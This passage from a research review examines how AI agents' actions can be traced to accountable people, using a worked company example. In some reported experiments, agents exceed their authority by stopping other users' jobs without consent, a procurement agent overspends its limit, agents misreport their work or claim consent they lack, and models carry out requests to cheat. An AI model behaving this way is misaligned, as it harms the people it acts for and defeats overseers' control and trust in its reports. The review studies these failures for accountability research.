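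Later methods report higher scores. Of those from 2026, *ASCon* (2026) reports the highest, 81.58% for agents and 63.90% for steps. These are macro-accuracies, which give each category equal weight, and they come from a different dataset, with Who&When used only as an additional test. They therefore can't be compared directly with the earlier 14% step accuracy on Who&When. *StepFinder* (2026) reports a gain of more than 200% over the step-by-step method on Who&When's harder, hand-built system. Zhang and colleagues had measured that method's accuracy there at 7% to 9%, so even tripling it would probably leave most steps misidentified.

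A method can also name the right agent for the wrong reason. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o read whole logs from the hand-built system and named the right agent in 59.77% of cases but the right step in only 6.90%. An agent usually acts many times in a log, so a method can blame it for a harmless step and still get credit for naming the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that models encode more about the cause than their answers express, which better methods could extract. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, so its scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

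Even the step scores can mislead, because if errors tend to occur early, a method can score well just by guessing early steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound, and therefore measures how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone. It also cites arguments from other studies that asking for a single faulty step often makes no sense. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about harm that results from many individually reasonable actions.

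An investigator also may not know what the right result would have been. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mostly withholds the correct answers for this reason. Harbour Foods knows it wanted forty bottles, but it may never know which supplier would have been best.

A company shouldn't let causal attribution decide which person has to answer for a failure. Suppose Ben owned the payment checker and Ana the buyer, and the company called in whichever manager owned the agent that a model identified as the cause. At the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' best method, the model would pick the wrong agent in nearly half the cases, and the company would often call in the wrong manager. Assigning accountability in advance, as Reid and colleagues suggest, avoids this problem, and the company can still use the model's finding as a lead for repairs.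 Zhang and colleagues found the methods more useful for that purpose, since over many failures all three correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system caused the most failures.

### An agent told that it is responsible

Some failures have no obvious culprit because every agent did its own part and none checked the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible on the test data, so the agents had to choose between them.

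Teams generally caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a company can't infer from one task how a team will behave on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished software on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap, but this doesn't prove cause because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. On the recommender, the same behaviours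 accounted for only 16%, which wasn't statistically significant.

They then changed how the teams were organised. A safety lead was one programmer whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. A safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table shows the average change in safety score compared with an ordinary team, in percentage points:

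| Change | Sepsis task | Recommender task |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Both | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The lead alone closed the sepsis gap on average, though not for every model, and did almost nothing for the recommender. The combination was the most reliable. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

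Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system also didn't reliably close the gap. Like the lead, these programmers were told to fix safety problems in anyone's code, so permission alone doesn't explain the lead's success. It seems to matter that the duty belonged to one agent. This is a reason to worry about the sponsor group of forty people, although an experiment on software can't establish how people would behave.

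A higher safety score doesn't always mean a better decision. Software that treated every patient would get a perfect score but cost $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their target, which is a sensible way to measure what changes in a team, but that choice may not be correct. They also tested only Claude models.

The lead agent's responsibility is an instruction that changes what it does. It doesn't make the agent accountable, because the agent can't face consequences. If the software sent home a patient who then died of sepsis, the hospital would need to know which person chose to use it, decided how to test it and accepted the conflict between cost and safety.

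Companies could easily confuse the two, because "safety lead" looks like a job title. If Harbour Foods gave one of its agents the duty to check every restocking run, it should record that duty as a role with a human owner.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

Srinivasan and colleagues' teams shared a task, but Ana and Ben might each have an agent and want different things from the same budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent against a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four environments: researchers sharing a computing budget, developers trying to merge code before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups arranging a meal or trip.

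The coordinator generally did better than the teams of separate agents, even when those agents could message one another. With Claude Opus 5, teams achieved 30% of the best possible value from the computing budget, compared with 64% for the coordinator. In the clinic, teams booked the urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the displaced patient in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. In the meal and trip scenarios, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did.

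Larger teams had a problem that resembles diffusion of responsibility. In the computing environment, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

The environment let each agent control everybody's computing jobs, and some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. A company that judged its agents only by the group's results could therefore reward them for exceeding their authority.

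In the meal and trip scenarios, agents often committed an order before reading their messages. In 94% to 99% of the completed team runs, the user's request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's context at the time in only 47% to 67%. A log therefore needs to record both when Ana sent the buyer a correction and when it entered the buyer's context.

Agents also made claims about people without the information to support them, in 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. If the buyer tells Ben's agent that Ana has agreed to something, Ben's agent should look for her approval in the record. Claude models judged whether claims were supported and whether there was consent, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check those judgements against human ones.

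Appointing a lead agent had mixed results. It helped at every team size in the computing environment. For meals and trips, the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and allowed only a lead to check out. Agents honoured the request in 47.4% of these reruns, barely more than the 45.5% when nothing was changed. It worked better to have the software block checkout until the agent had read its messages, which brought the figure to 73.1%.

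The results don't settle whether Harbour Foods should use one shared agent. A coordinator receives everyone's requests in a single context, which makes it easier to set priorities. But it may also hold several people's credentials, the situation in which So and colleagues found the danger. Paliskara and colleagues didn't measure whether the coordinator used one person's authority to act for another, and So and colleagues didn't measure coordination. A reasonable compromise would be a shared agent that plans for Ana and Ben but has to obtain the right person's credential for each action.

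### Which links the experiments tested

Each design covers a different part of the chain:

| Experiment | Link it tested | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| So and colleagues | From the credentials in a workspace to the person they belong to | Cases in which one user has permission to use another's account |
| *Agents of Chaos* | From an instruction to the owner's authority | How often agents get this wrong |
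| Zhang and colleagues | From a failed workflow to an agent and a step | On whose authority the agent acted |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | From a role to the duties an agent carries out | Any person who answers for the role |
| Paliskara and colleagues | From several users to one shared resource | Whether a coordinator keeps their authority separate |

No experiment in the table tests delegation as a company would use it. None gave an agent a written limit and an end date from a named person, then lowered the limit or withdrew the authority mid-task. Reid and colleagues' procurement agent, which closed a deal above its corrected limit, is an example without a measured failure rate. The experiments also don't test what happens when an owner leaves, or when one person owns both the agent that spends and the agent that checks the spending.

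These experiments leave out the last link, from a role to a person. Testing it would require human investigators. Researchers could stage an incident in a simulation such as AppWorld, where they know whose account every action used, and give investigators records of varying quality. They could measure how often the investigators name the right agent, delegation and person, and how long they take. A second group could receive the same records with the agents' explanations added. Given what the agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported about their work, those explanations might well make the investigators slower and more confident in the wrong answer.

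## Studies of people: what being named as responsible changes

Recording Ana as the buyer's owner gives a supplier or the board someone to question, which helps only if she can answer. It may also make her check the buyer's work more carefully. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied whether holding people accountable makes them check more carefully, mostly using simulated cockpits.

### Accountability and automation bias

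Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured this bias in eighty students performing a simulated flight task with 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid did not announce six of the events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave wrong advice on six other events, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate. Overall, students with the aid still responded correctly to more events, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it.

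Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces such errors. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants in that study's flight simulation checked the automation more and showed less automation bias when the researchers made them responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

The evidence from professional pilots is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also found less bias among people who perceived themselves as accountable. However, careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so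 these results don't show that assigning responsibility to someone makes them careful.

Kupfer and colleagues ran a closer test of what a sponsor field might do. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to play recruiters and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard scored the applicants, and the researchers had planted three errors for each job. One group read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check the relevant information. Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the scores. This group also read that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

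People in the responsibility group felt more responsible than a control group (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't check more, whereas people who had read about errors did. Checking seems to have helped, since participants who looked at more of the detailed pages tended to choose more of the suitable applicants. With about 31 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect of responsibility. It still suggests that Ana would benefit more from a list of the buyer's typical mistakes, such as confusing bottles with cases, than from a reminder that she is its sponsor.

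Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

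There seems to be no published replication of the 2000 study with current AI agents. A preregistered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, comes close. Participants forecast product demand, and the researchers vary whether participants are accountable for the AI tool's errors. The trial began in October 2025 and should end in December 2027.

Accountability can also make people rely on AI too little. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people classified blurred images, and after each answer they saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Everyone had a short video call at the end, but half knew beforehand that the researcher would use the call to review how often they had followed the AI. That half switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower,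 even though only accuracy could earn them a bonus.

The findings may differ from those of the flight simulation because participants expected to answer for different things. Almog's participants expected a review of their AI use, whereas Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's had to answer for results. If the board of Harbour Foods asks Ana how often she overrides the buyer, she may start overriding good orders to look diligent. The board would do better to ask how many bad orders got through.

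### Dishonesty by delegation

An owner may also want an agent to do something that the owner would rather not ask for openly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which people report die rolls and earn more for higher numbers. In the first study, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or had a machine do it, with instructions given in one of three ways:

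| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less bad, because people can get a false report without explicitly asking for one.

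The 15% figure does not show that the other 85% set out to cheat. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would appear honest about 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the sizes of the reported numbers, but random settings would raise those too. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

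When 390 other people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked it of machines no more than of humans. A tax version of the experiment found only a small difference between the two. But human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% in the tax version and 95% in the die game. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and current ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions reduced compliance the most.

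An employee who refuses to mislead a supplier is a check on Ana, and a company may lose that check if it replaces the employee with an agent. The chain should therefore record the goals she sets as well as the spending limits. If she tells the buyer to cut costs by 10% "whatever it takes" and it invents a rival quote, the €5,000 limit in her delegation doesn't show her part in the lie. The experiments don't establish whether being named would have made her choose different words, because they didn't vary whether people had to justify their instructions.

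### Who gets the blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examines how people divide responsibility when a team causes harm and nobody knows which member was at fault. Across four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and caused harm, for example by discriminating against applicants. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human.

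Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale (standardised effects of 0.24 to 0.71). It appeared even when participants imagined being the human in the team, which is surprising because people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. The results fit the explanation that people see an AI as less autonomous and so treat the human as the one who could have acted differently.

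The experiments were not preregistered and used imagined cases from a single industry. The human was also a teammate, and observers might blame a supervisor like Ana even more. Blame on a rating scale also doesn't always lead to consequences. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025) found that people held selfish decision-makers more responsible when they followed an AI's advice than when they followed a human's, but didn't punish them more.

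*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it. Philosophers who describe a responsibility gap worry about the opposite danger, that nobody will be justly to blame.

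One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a misleading reading of another tank. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that managers had ignored recurring faults and designers had left out information the operators needed.

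In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while that software was driving. But attention quickly turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Elish chose these accidents to illustrate moral crumple zones, so they can't show how common such zones are. Together with Nyilasy and colleagues' results, though, they make it plausible that an accountability chain could create one. If every trace ends at Ana, the people who chose the vendor or cut her team may escape scrutiny.

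### Answering for a decision someone else made

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, found a more ordinary version of this problem in interviews with 16 US workers who use AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. They distinguish three positions that an AI system can occupy:

| Position | Example | What the workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software flags possible problems in a scan, and a radiologist decides | Warnings about when the system is unreliable, in a form that suits their expertise |
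| Arbiter | Software approves or refuses a loan, and a banker tells the customer | Reasons and alternatives to pass on, and a way to correct a case |
| Manager | Software assigns shifts, or its recommendation becomes the default | The rules behind its choices, a way to challenge repeated patterns, and colleagues to discuss them with |

The bankers were in the most awkward position. One said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another could not explain why the system had approved one applicant and refused a friend in a very similar situation. Customers had a named person to question but learned very little by asking. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers stay accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide has shifted to the AI.

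Each position in the study matched a single industry, so some of the differences may come from banking or medicine itself. The distinction is still useful because Ana's position can change without anyone editing the register. The buyer is her assistant when it proposes orders and she decides, but it becomes an arbiter if it rejects a supplier's offer by itself and she has to explain why.

### What a named owner needs

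Companies can accept Elish's argument and still name people. A reasonable reply is that the people they hold accountable must also have authority, information and time. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that transparency, explanations and human review, even together, leave much of the accountability problem unsolved. It reports that people who had come to rely on an AI system were less able to detect even its obvious errors. The studies above suggest that an owner also needs to be competent and to accept the role.

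The owner needs authority to stop the agent, change its limits and, where possible, reverse its decisions. Without this authority, Ana would be in the same position as the bankers. She also needs information about what the agent did and how it tends to fail. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked this kind of information about their reactor.

She has to be competent enough to use that information, as EU law will require of people who oversee high-risk systems. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, identifies users' misunderstanding of a system as a significant contributor to harm and recommends qualification standards. The radiologists' results suggest that qualifications alone won't be enough.

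Time matters because people check less when checking is a burden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Success*, a business magazine, reports second-hand that 98% of managers in a study asked for an additional review when it was free, but only 45% did when it had a cost. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which includes an experiment with 180 people, attributes over-reliance partly to badly designed incentives. If Harbour Foods judges Ana only by how quickly orders go out, she has an incentive not to check.

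Finally, Ana should accept the role before the agent starts work. The pilot studies tentatively suggest that feeling accountable matters more than being assigned responsibility, and she is unlikely to feel accountable for an agent she doesn't know she owns.

### Three agents and three hundred

Suppose each agent places 20 orders a day, a proper check takes two minutes, and Ana has two hours a day for checking. With three agents, she has 60 orders to check, which takes all of her two hours. With 300 agents, she has 6,000, which would take 200 hours.

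*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on agents in smaller companies, describes two arrangements that fit these cases. An agent can prepare each action for a person to approve, or it can complete standard cases alone and escalate every deviation. Ana could use either with three agents. With 300, she could handle only the cases they escalate, and she would probably miss errors they don't escalate, much as Skitka's students missed events their aid didn't announce.

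She could spend one hour on escalated orders and the other on a random sample of 30 that no agent had flagged. If 1% of orders contain a particular error, her chance of having at least one in the sample on a given day is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Over ten working days she would sample 300 orders, and the chance would rise to about 95%. By then, the agents would have placed around 600 faulty orders. The calculation also assumes that she recognises the error when she sees it, and the studies of automation bias give reason to doubt that she would. She can therefore use sampling to learn that a role needs fixing, but it won't stop most of the individual mistakes.

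| Condition | 3 agents | 300 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can pause one agent and take over its work | She can pause them all, but nobody could do their work by hand |
| Information | She can read each agent's orders | She sees samples, totals and whatever the agents escalate |
| Competence | She needs to understand purchasing and three agents | She also needs to understand sampling and escalation rules |
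| Time | Two hours covers every order | Two hours covers 1% of orders |
| Acceptance | She can review each agent before agreeing to own it | She can realistically review roles, not each agent |

How much Ana can reasonably answer for depends heavily on whether the 300 agents are copies in one role or fill 300 different roles. If they are all buyers with the same instructions, what she learns from one faulty order may help her correct the rest, and she can reasonably answer for the limits, the escalation rule and the decision to keep them running. If they do 300 different jobs, she can't know how each one fails. Every role would still have an owner, so the anchoring condition would hold, but Ana would be close to being a moral crumple zone.

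Harbour Foods could divide the roles among more people, as long as each has the time and authority to oversee their share. It could also limit what each agent may do so that the company can afford the errors nobody catches. Even one €5,000 order from each of 300 buyers would commit €1.5 million, so a low budget shared by all of them would protect both the company and Ana. She should also be able to refuse more agents, and the record should show when she refused and who, if anyone, overruled her.

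## Measurements and surveys: how often deployed agents can be traced

No study has measured what share of the AI agents in use can be traced to a principal. The oil supplier can see how the buyer identifies itself, but not what Harbour Foods has on file. Harbour Foods can check its own register, which lists only the agents that somebody entered. The available figures come from one of these two positions, and most don't measure whether an agent can be traced to a person.

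### What products disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the latest edition of a survey that began in 2024. It documents 30 widely used products as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which companies build agents.

For 21 of the 30 products, they found no documented practice of identifying the agent as an AI to users or third parties by default. Seven products publish a stable name for their web requests and the network addresses they use, so a website can check whether a request under that name really comes from the agent. Six use a name like the Chrome browser's and connect from a home or local address, which makes them look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

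Staufer and colleagues read public documents and wrote to the developers, but they didn't test how the products behave. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, so some products may disclose more than the index shows. Signing has spread since the cutoff. According to CHEQ, a security vendor, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs its bots and agents, and Google began signing requests from its bots and crawlers in June. The signing method is still an IETF draft, but it is further along than most of the proposals for recording delegation, because a working group's version has replaced the individual draft by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

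A signature of this kind identifies the product. If Harbour Foods used ChatGPT Agent as its buyer, the supplier could prove that OpenAI's product sent order 1182, but it would need other evidence to connect the order to Harbour Foods. Platforms for building agents generally leave disclosure to the customer, so Ana would have to make sure the correspondent's emails mention that an AI wrote them.

### What websites see

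Websites may refuse an agent that gives its name, or send it a different page. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, sent the 10,000 most popular websites two requests that differed only in the name given, one as an ordinary Chrome browser and one as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's agent uses to fetch pages. The sites returned the same page to both in 74% of cases, returned a different page to ChatGPT-User in 5%, and refused it in 21%. Refusal rates ranged from 18% to 28% across the AI names they tried, while only 0.5% of sites refused a request under the name of the Firefox browser.

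The researchers conclude that sites now refuse agents for honestly identifying themselves. But their own requests claimed to come from OpenAI and actually came from a university network, so a site that checks addresses would have been right to refuse them. Anthropic's real page fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. If that rate held generally, only about 5% of sites would refuse a genuine agent from a large vendor.

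A small company is in a worse position. If Harbour Foods runs an open-source agent from its own office, it has no published address range to prove a well-known name. It can give an unfamiliar name, which 5.7% of sites refused when the researchers tried one, or it can pretend to be Chrome and get in almost everywhere. Pretending to be Chrome is tempting, and it removes the first link that an outside investigator would look for.

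Websites can sometimes recognise an agent that hides its name. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sent six agent products to a website they had built and recorded details of each connection, along with mouse movements and typing. A simple classifier told the six apart, and separated them from people and conventional crawlers, with 100% accuracy. This was a controlled test on one site, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. The classifier identifies only the product, so it could not distinguish between two companies that use the same one.

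Arkose Labs, which sells software for detecting and managing bots, found that in 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate in the third quarter of 2026, the website received no verified information about the agent's identity or the party it was acting for. Stojan (2026) reports the figure in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, a contributed article on VentureBeat.

Arkose Labs has a commercial interest in this number because it markets a product for sorting out what it calls "non-disclosing good agents". The percentage also depends on its software correctly identifying which sessions came from agents and which of those were legitimate. An agent that gave its true name without proof would presumably still count among the 97.7%. A high figure is plausible because few products in the index offered any means of verification, but one vendor's classification is not enough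 to justify precision to a tenth of a percent.

### Signed code

Public code repositories offer better evidence because they permanently record each change, called a commit, under somebody's account. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects for *Agent or Human?*. In the most recent period, from June 2025 to August 2026, about 6% of commits carried the signature of one of five coding agents.

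The true share is higher by an unknown amount. Users can remove or replace Claude Code's signature and turn off Cursor's, and the study left out OpenAI's Codex because the study's detection rules couldn't identify its commits. In the data, "human" means only that no recognised signature was present. An earlier study cited in the paper found explicit traces of an agent in 5% of 6,618 contributions labelled as human in a dataset.

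Horikawa and colleagues also tested whether software could identify agent commits without their signatures. They hid the signatures and trained detectors on the remaining data, such as the length of the commit message. At the real proportion of agent commits, the best detector's precision was 0.332, so about two out of three commits it flagged had no agent signature. They conclude that detection can help decide which commits to review but can't replace a record made at the time of the commit.

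Principal attribution works better, at least when the agent signs the commit. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent adds itself as co-author and its user remains the main author, so the commit records both. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found 7.79 million commits with Claude as co-author in 13 months, from 185,517 distinct authors. Unsigned commits can often still be traced to a developer's account, but they don't record the agent. In either case, the person behind the account may be unknown, and a developer who commits code for an employer may not be the principal.

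Project rules might increase disclosure. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies from popular open-source projects and found that 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use, while 46.6% give no guidance on disclosure. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) compared eight mainstream scientific projects, all of which ask for disclosure, with 11 quantum computing projects, three of which do. The median project disclosed AI use on 4.56% of proposed changes in the first group and 0.43% in the second. The groups differ in other ways, so the rules may not explain the gap. One person can also distort such rates. In one project, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

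### Seventeen thousand owners on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and soon advertised 1.5 million of them. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reported that the platform's database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person. Wiz counted the records after finding a key in the website's public code that opened the entire database.

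Wiz benefits from publicity for a dramatic security failure, but the numbers came from the platform's own records. An average of 88 agents per owner doesn't show that a typical owner had anywhere near that many, although Wiz concluded that people were "operating fleets of bots". Anyone could register agents in bulk with a short script, so a few people could have created most of them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents, or 12% of the registered total, ever posted or commented.

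Later data seem to contradict the ratio. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) examined 106,916 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that were linked to Moltbook agents as their owners. Only eight had more than one agent. Most likely, the two studies counted different things. A script could register an agent in one step, and a person claimed it afterwards through X. Many of the 1.5 million agents probably never had a confirmed owner. If so, dividing them among 17,000 people overstates how many each person ran.

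Zerhoudi and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that there were no bot farms, because one person can open several X accounts, and 71.1% of the accounts they examined had a default picture and no description. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four Moltbook accounts wrote 32% of all comments over two weeks, with posts coordinated to within a second. Their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

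The number of people behind a group of agents matters whenever somebody treats each agent's opinion as independent. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook in their discussion of Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many to fake a consensus or manipulate a reputation system. Suppose the buyer chooses an oil supplier by reading ratings from 100 other purchasing agents, and one person controls 88 of them. The buyer sees overwhelming agreement, although at most 13 people have given an opinion. One person may have good reasons to run many agents, but a rating system should count that person only once.

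Registries on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, show a similar concentration. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) traced 10,000 agents to 394 owner wallets, and ten wallets held just over half of the agents. But the wallet that holds an agent doesn't always belong to its operator. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a platform-linked account that received 6,975 agent registrations and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. A count made before the transfers would have shown one owner instead of thousands.

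Only one of these Moltbook studies went on to contact the people. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, wanted to interview owners. Of the 181,946 agents in their data, 97% displayed an owner's X account. In August they looked up the accounts behind 1,494 agents that had been active for at least four weeks:

| Result of the search | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
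| Usable email address | 58 | 4% |
| Direct message on X only | 1,180 | 79% |
| No way to make contact | 256 | 17% |

Most of the 256 had an owner's account that no longer existed under that name. This was only months after the agents had been active. The sample also favoured agents with sustained activity, so agents outside it were probably harder to trace. A court might trace more owners by ordering X to disclose its information about an account. But an ordinary person with a complaint could get from the owner field, which was 97% complete, to an email address in one case out of 25.

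### What organisations report

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, pooled several surveys in a June 2026 research note. Stojan reports that 43% of organisations rely on shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity. About 68% can't reliably tell agents' activity from people's in their logs.

These figures suggest that two of the problems described earlier, shared credentials and impersonation, are common, but the percentages are rough. The note combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods, and the association describes it as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. Stojan doesn't give the samples or the wording of the questions. A company can also have both problems, so adding 43% and 31% doesn't show that three quarters of companies have at least one.

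None of these percentages shows how many organisations keep an inventory of their agents or name an owner for each one. Jai Dargan, who runs the identity company Hydden, told Stojan that most enterprises can't say who created an agent or who authorised its access, but he gave no count, and he sells a remedy. A reliable count would be hard to get from a survey, because managers can report only the agents they know about. Stojan also cites a survey by Sapio Research, commissioned by the security company BlackFog, in which 49% of employees in the US and UK used AI tools that their employer hadn't approved. Most of those tools may be simple chatbots, but an agent that an employee set up without approval wouldn't appear in an inventory.

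Enterprises' confidence varies greatly with the question. In one survey for Arkose Labs, 98% of enterprises were confident they could distinguish people from AI agents. In the company's February 2026 survey of 300 enterprise leaders, only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Quoting only the first figure would be badly misleading, but the two results don't show that confidence collapsed, because "very confident" is a stricter standard than "confident" and proving a cause is harder than spotting an agent.

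### Whether the two kinds of evidence agree

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differing definitions of "agent". Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* announced that "agent traffic" had passed a threshold because more than half of internet traffic was non-human, a category that would include every search crawler. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* cites data from the company Human Security showing that agents and agentic browsers grew enormously in 2025 but remained a tiny percentage of total traffic. Akamai saw requests from AI bots grow by 42% while traffic it classed as agentic fell. According to PPC Land, the content licensing company TollBit's definition counts software that loads a single page for a user. Because the definitions differ, one company's traffic total should not be multiplied by another's disclosure rate.

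The studies closest to the question of tracing also count different things:

| Source | What it counts | How far a trace gets |
|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | Products | The vendor |
| Arkose's traffic report | Sessions its software attributes to agents | Usually no verified identity |
| Horikawa and colleagues | Signed commits | The coding agent, often with a developer's account |
| Wiz | Registered accounts, some possibly scripts or people | An owner record, if there is one |
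| Lai and colleagues | Active Moltbook agents | An X account, and sometimes a person |
| Cloud Security Alliance note | Whatever respondents regard as agents | The company's own opinion of its records |

An agent that is anonymous to outsiders may still be traceable inside the company that runs it. Harbour Foods can have a complete record leading from its buying agent to Ana even if the agent looks like Chrome to the supplier. Arkose's 97.7% therefore doesn't refute a company's claim to know its own agents. It does cast doubt on the 98% who felt able to recognise agents in general, since so few agents prove what they are and some products imitate a browser. The less flattering self-reports fit the outside evidence better. Companies that share accounts among agents, or can't find agents in their own logs, would have little to tell a supplier who asked.

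A company could measure its own traceability without relying on opinions. Harbour Foods could ask its suppliers for 50 orders chosen at random from their records, then try to name the agent instance, the delegation and the owner behind each. Because the sample comes from the suppliers, it would include orders from agents that nobody had registered. If Harbour Foods traced all 50, it could be about 95% confident that it can trace at least 94% of such orders.

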